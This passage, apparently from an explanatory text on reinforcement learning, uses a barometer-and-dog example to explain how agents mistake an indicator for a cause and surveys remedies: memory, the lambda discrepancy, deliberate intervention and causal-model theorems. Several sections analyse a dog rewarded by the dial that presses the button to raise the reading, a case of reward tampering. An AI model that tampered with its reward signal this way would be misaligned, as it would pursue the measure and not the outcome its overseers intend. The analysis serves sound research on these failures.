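This is almost as high as the value of waiting, although the true value is −1. Remembering the last two actions would only delay the problem by one period. A bit that stays at 1 once the dog has pressed would solve it completely, so a short memory can handle a lasting effect if it stores the right information. But the designer has to work out what to store, or the network has to learn it.

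### The lambda discrepancy

An agent can check for missing information without knowing what is missing. Allen and colleagues estimate the value of the same policy twice, with two settings of λ, such as 0 for one-step updates and 1 for full returns. They call the difference the *lambda discrepancy*:

discrepancy = ‖Q with λ₁ − Q with λ₂‖

The bars stand for an average size of the difference over observations and actions, for instance the square root of the mean squared difference.

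In a fully observed environment, the two estimates agree for every policy. In partially observed environments, Allen and colleagues prove that if one policy has a non-zero discrepancy, almost every policy does. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy picked at random has zero probability of being one. The proof relies on the discrepancy being the size of an analytic function of the policy, and such a function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.

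The theorem does not rule out environments in which the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues built one, called Parity Check. The agent sees two colours in turn and then must go up or down depending on whether they match. Every observation has an expected return of zero, so the two estimates agree even though the agent needs to remember the colours. Giving the agent a random one-bit memory almost always breaks the symmetry and reveals a discrepancy. The theorem also concerns converged values, so a discrepancy early in training may only mean that the estimates are still poor.

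For a dog that always presses at a low reading, one-step updates give the press a value of 1.43, while the full return averages −1. Allen and colleagues give later visits less weight, according to the discount factor, which would raise the one-step value to 1.49.

The same comparison for other dogs shows what the gap can detect:

| Dog that presses at a low reading | One-step value of pressing | Full-return value | Gap |
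|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton's dog, without memory | 1.43 | −1.00 | 2.43 |
| The same dog with the remembered bit | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Dog in a house where the needle controls the weather | 3.86 | 3.86 | 0 |
| Dog rewarded according to the dial | 6.60 | 6.60 | 0 |
| Dog with the bit, valuing presses from its owner's record | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0 |

A gap between the two estimates at the press therefore distinguishes mistaken pressing of Ashton's kind from effective control and tampering, in both of which a high reading is worth the same whoever produced it. The gap doesn't reveal the last dog's mistake, because that error comes from what the owner knew and is present in both estimates.

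The check also needs data in which the dog presses. With independent pressure, a dog that waits for a high reading and never presses has no gap, because its high readings are all genuine. It follows one of the exceptional policies in the theorem. If it instead presses at 1% of low readings, the gap for pressing is about 4.8, larger than for the habitual presser, because its stored value for a high reading is still nearly 5.12. But the gap averaged over all its actions is only about 0.34, compared with 1.40 for the habitual presser, so someone looking for mistaken pressing should examine the gap for each action separately.

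One-step updates and full returns can also give different values when the dog has never pressed the button. If pressure persists, a high reading that follows a low one is less trustworthy than a high reading at the start. For a dog that sees only the dial and waits for a high reading, one-step updates then give waiting a value of 0.94, while full returns give it 0.16. The gap shows that the observation leaves something out, but the designer still has to find out what.

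Allen and colleagues tested the measure in their T-shaped maze, using a fixed policy that goes up at the junction two thirds of the time. As they made more squares look alike, the discrepancy grew from zero. They then used the measure to learn a memory for several small problems from the research literature. They generated random policies, picked the one with the largest discrepancy and adjusted a memory function to reduce that discrepancy. Agents that learned a policy using this memory did better than agents without it, over 30 runs with different random seeds. On one of the problems, Parity Check, agents without memory did no better than random behaviour.

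In their largest test, Allen and colleagues added the discrepancy to a recurrent version of PPO, the on-policy algorithm from the icy maze. The agent learned two value estimates with different λ, and training penalised the difference between them. They ran it 30 times in each of four environments: Battleship, a Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its surroundings, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover has to remember which rocks it has sampled. Battleship has about 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and this Pac-Man about 5⁴⁰⁰.

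The agent with the penalty learned faster and finished significantly better than ordinary recurrent PPO in all four. In the larger RockSample, agents without the penalty soon learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. On the small problems, a recurrent network alone was close to optimal, so the penalty made little difference. The barometer problem is even smaller, and ordinary recurrent memory might well be enough for it.

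### Pressing on purpose

A dog that never presses provides no data about pressing, so it may need a reason to try. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020), Volodin, Wichers and Nixon trained agents to look for evidence against their own causal models. Their system learns a causal graph from the agent's experience, designs a temporary reward for producing results that contradict the graph, trains the agent on this reward and learns a new graph from the enlarged data.

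They compared three such rewards. For a given arrow in the graph, say from A to B, *Edge* rewards the agent for making A high while B is low. *Node* rewards the agent for setting one variable to a chosen value while changing little else. *Loss* rewards the agent for reaching situations that the current graph predicts badly.

The experiments took place in a grid world where the agent eats food to stay alive and collects keys to open chests. In one fixed map, the agent has to pick up the key before it can reach the food, so it usually holds a key when its health rises. Volodin and colleagues made food sometimes appear where there was none, which made the true cause harder to identify. Agents that moved at random or pursued the ordinary reward almost always learned a model in which keys improve health. To refute that model, an agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

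Volodin and colleagues ran each method 10 times with 0, 5 and 20 interventions. The median number of episodes that Loss and Edge needed to find the correct graph fell as the number of interventions rose. In a larger map, the system found the correct graph only with interventions. Loss did best on the fixed map, because Edge and Node rely on guesses about which arrow or variable to test. The researchers judged success by whether the graph was correct and didn't test whether the agent then got more reward.

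In the barometer example, the dog would receive an Edge reward for the supposed arrow from reading to weather when it met rain after a high reading. It meets rain after 18% of genuine high readings and 50% of presses. If pressure has a 75% chance of persisting, it meets rain after 66% of presses made at a low reading. The dog would therefore learn to press, and the weather on its walks would contradict the arrow.

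But Ashton's DQN dogs had already collected thousands of such walks without connecting them to the press. Volodin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in an example where two hidden states look alike and the agent's previous action determines which one it is in. Their graphs link each step only to the next, so the best graph depends on how often the agent took that action, and no amount of data can remove that dependence. A dog would need the remembered bit before it could learn the right lesson from a deliberate press.

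Deliberate intervention would help more if the indicator were hard to reach. Pressing the button takes one action, so a dog that acts at random soon does it. If it took ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, a dog acting at random would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Volodin and colleagues prove that random behaviour is enough, given unlimited data, when some causal graph fits every observation perfectly, but the barometer is too noisy for any graph to do so.

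*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) extends the approach by dropping the assumption that one causal graph always holds. The agent uses curiosity-driven interventions to learn a set of graphs and the hidden conditions that switch between them. The barometer fits this description well, since the arrow from pressure to reading is present after the agent waits and absent after it presses. The method handled such switches in synthetic tasks and with a robot arm, but neither involves an indicator that the agent mistakes for a cause.

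### Correcting confounded records

If the dog can't press for itself, it has to correct the records it is given. The owner in the earlier example could see the true pressure and pressed only when it was high, so sun followed 70% of the presses. *Causal adjustment* corrects for this with Cartwright's method, which holds the other causes of the outcome fixed and averages over them. The variables held fixed must account for every common cause of the presses and the weather, and must not include consequences of the press, such as the reading that follows. The record also has to contain some presses at every level of these variables, because the effect of pressing is unknown at any level without them.

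The owner's record fails because it leaves out the pressure. What it does establish about low readings is very little. The owner pressed at 10% of them, and sun followed 70% of the time. At the other 90% nobody pressed, and without further assumptions a press there might have been followed by sun always or never. The chance of sun if the dog presses at every low reading therefore lies between

0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0 = 7% and 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 1 = 97%

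The true figure is 34%. Pressing would be better than the coat only if the chance of sun were above about 69%. That threshold is well inside the range, so the record can't show whether the dog should press. Statisticians call such an effect *not identified*. A longer record would not narrow the range.

The dog needs information from outside the record to narrow it. Knowing that the button doesn't affect the weather would be enough, but that is what the dog is trying to learn. A better source would be a child who visits the house and presses the button at random. Sun would follow 34% of the child's presses at low readings, and the dog wouldn't need to know anything about the pressure.

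*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. In the paper's example, even unlimited data on two correlated variables don't reveal which one causes the other without further assumptions.

Deep reinforcement learning is also subject to this error. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that learning off-policy from an unknown policy may introduce biases, often because that policy and the one being learned don't share the same observations or actions. The owner and the dog have this kind of mismatch.

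### Would a capable agent learn the right model anyway?

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best possible decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, a complete causal model of everything that affects its reward can be recovered from those decisions. A designer might therefore hope that a good enough agent will work out for itself what the button does, which would make these measures unnecessary.

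The changes are interventions that alter a variable by a rule depending only on that variable's own value, such as setting it to "high" or swapping high and low, as well as random mixtures of such interventions. The agent has to cope with all of them, for every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. The theorem also assumes that

- the agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect anything else that matters for its reward
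- no one decision rule is best under all circumstances
- the person extracting the model knows how the reward depends on the decision and the environment.

It holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the reward but not its average.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a dog only has to choose whether to wear a coat, and the dial is covered. An experimenter tells it, "With probability q I will force the pressure high. Otherwise I will make it rain." The chance of sun is then 0.9q. The coat is better when the chance of sun is below 3/7, so a well-informed dog leaves it at home once q exceeds 47.6%. The experimenter doesn't need to know the 0.9 in advance and can calculate it from the observed switching point, because (3/7)/0.476 = 0.9.

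The experimenter can now test whether the dog thinks the needle affects the weather, by telling it, "With probability q I will force the needle high. Otherwise I will make it rain." A dog with the right model knows that forcing the needle leaves a 50% chance of sun, so it switches to leaving its coat at home at q = 86%. It switches at the same point if the experimenter offers to force the needle low, which shows that the needle has no influence on the weather in its model. A dog that thought the needle affected the weather would switch at 52% for high and would never leave its coat at home for low. Richens and Everitt repeat such questions, working backwards from the reward to its causes and then to their causes, until they have recovered the whole graph.

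An agent whose decisions are slightly worse than optimal still yields an approximate causal model, though the model may lack weak causal links. When the shortfall in the agent's decisions is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. The researchers tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

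An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the agent in the theorem learns directly what has changed, while real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt partly answer this in advance by arguing that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. The post also objects that the proof concerns only behaviour. Someone can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's answers, but that doesn't mean the agent contains a separate model that it consults.

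### Later versions of the theorem

The restriction to decisions that affect nothing else excludes most of reinforcement learning, including the full barometer problem, where a press influences what the dog sees and therefore what it does next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and shows how to apply the result to partially observed problems.

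The worked example in their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, is structured much like the barometer problem. The agent's decision affects a variable B, another variable A helps to determine the reward, and the experimenter wants to know whether B influences A. The agent earns 1 for matching A. When the experimenter sets B to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets A to 1, the agent switches its decision at q = 5/7, which implies a 70% chance that A is 0 after B is set to 0. If B is the barometer reading and A is the weather, the same procedure could reveal a false belief that the reading influences the weather.

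However, its requirements are hard to meet. The person running it has to know which variables exist and what the decision directly affects, and be able to query an agent that responds optimally to every mixture of interventions. Such an agent would already avoid the dog's mistake.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes to the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent gets instructions such as "reach this state, then that one, or else do the following", and *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that its choices then determine the probability P of every transition in the environment with an error of at most

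√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.10 with 51-step goals and 0.05 with 201-step goals. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals it can't pursue together. The goal it chooses must be at least about as likely to succeed as the other, so a series of such choices can be used to estimate the transition probabilities. The bound doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, since they can behave optimally without learning any transition probabilities.

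The researchers tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, retraining the agent 10 times. As the agent learned to handle longer goals, the error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This happened even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

The result gives little reassurance about the barometer. It covers only fully observed environments, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables in other environments. Ashton's DQN dogs never pressed when they could see the pressure, so the theorem applies to the version of the problem in which they didn't make the mistake. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can pursue every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent needs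 more causal knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to cope with new goals.

### An agent trained in one environment

These theorems apply to agents that already cope with many changes or goals. Ashton's dogs learned in one house with one set of rewards, so the theorems don't imply that they have a causal model. Even the A2C dogs, which behaved perfectly when pressure was independent, could do so without a causal model. If a visitor forces the first reading, one of these dogs averages 0, while a dog that knew about the visitor would wait for a genuine high reading and average 3.12.

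Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent without an adequate causal model must do badly under some change to its environment. An evaluator can test for this by forcing the reading, disconnecting the button or altering how long pressure persists, then checking whether the agent's reward falls short of the best available. Passing a few such tests doesn't prove that the agent's model is right, since the theorem requires success under all such changes.

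Training in many different houses would give the dog a reason to learn what the button does, but Richens and Everitt caution that this isn't enough if the training data don't identify the causal model. For example, if the dog never learns whether it pressed the button, training it in more houses wouldn't solve the problem.

A planner can also allow for several possible environments from the start. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats changes in the environment as interventions and maintains a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the kind of environment the agent is in. A dog using this method could divide its belief between a house where the needle controls the weather and one where it doesn't, and plan accordingly. The paper proves that the usual exact planning methods still apply. It assumes the causal models are supplied and doesn't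 test whether an agent would learn them.

### Which remedy fits which cause

The repairs do different things for the three dogs that press when their designer would rather they didn't:

| Repair | Ashton's DQN dog | Dog that learns from its owner's record | Dog rewarded according to the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the last action | Stops: pressing is worth 1.59, waiting 2.73 | Still presses: 2.04 against 1.84 for the coat | Still presses |
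| Use full returns instead of one-step updates | Should stop, since pressing then averages −1 | Still presses | Still presses |
| Press deliberately to collect data | No change, since it already presses often | Stops after enough presses of its own, if it counts full returns | Still presses |
| Record the pressure | Waited for high pressure in all 10 runs | Stops only if the record also includes presses at low pressure | Still presses |

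For a dog like Ashton's, remembering the action is the easiest and most complete fix. Using full returns corrects the value of pressing, but the dog still can't tell genuine high readings from forced ones, so if it still presses occasionally, it will undervalue the genuine ones. The two fixes work well together because comparing one-step and full-return values shows whether the memory is missing something.

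None of these repairs stops the dog that is rewarded according to the dial. It values pressing at 6.60 and waiting at 5.33, and both figures are correct. Better memory or a better causal model can only help it find new ways to set the dial. Its owner has to change the reward, for instance by giving it for dry walks instead of high readings. The dog then has the same reward as Ashton's dogs, and if it keeps pressing, the other repairs apply.
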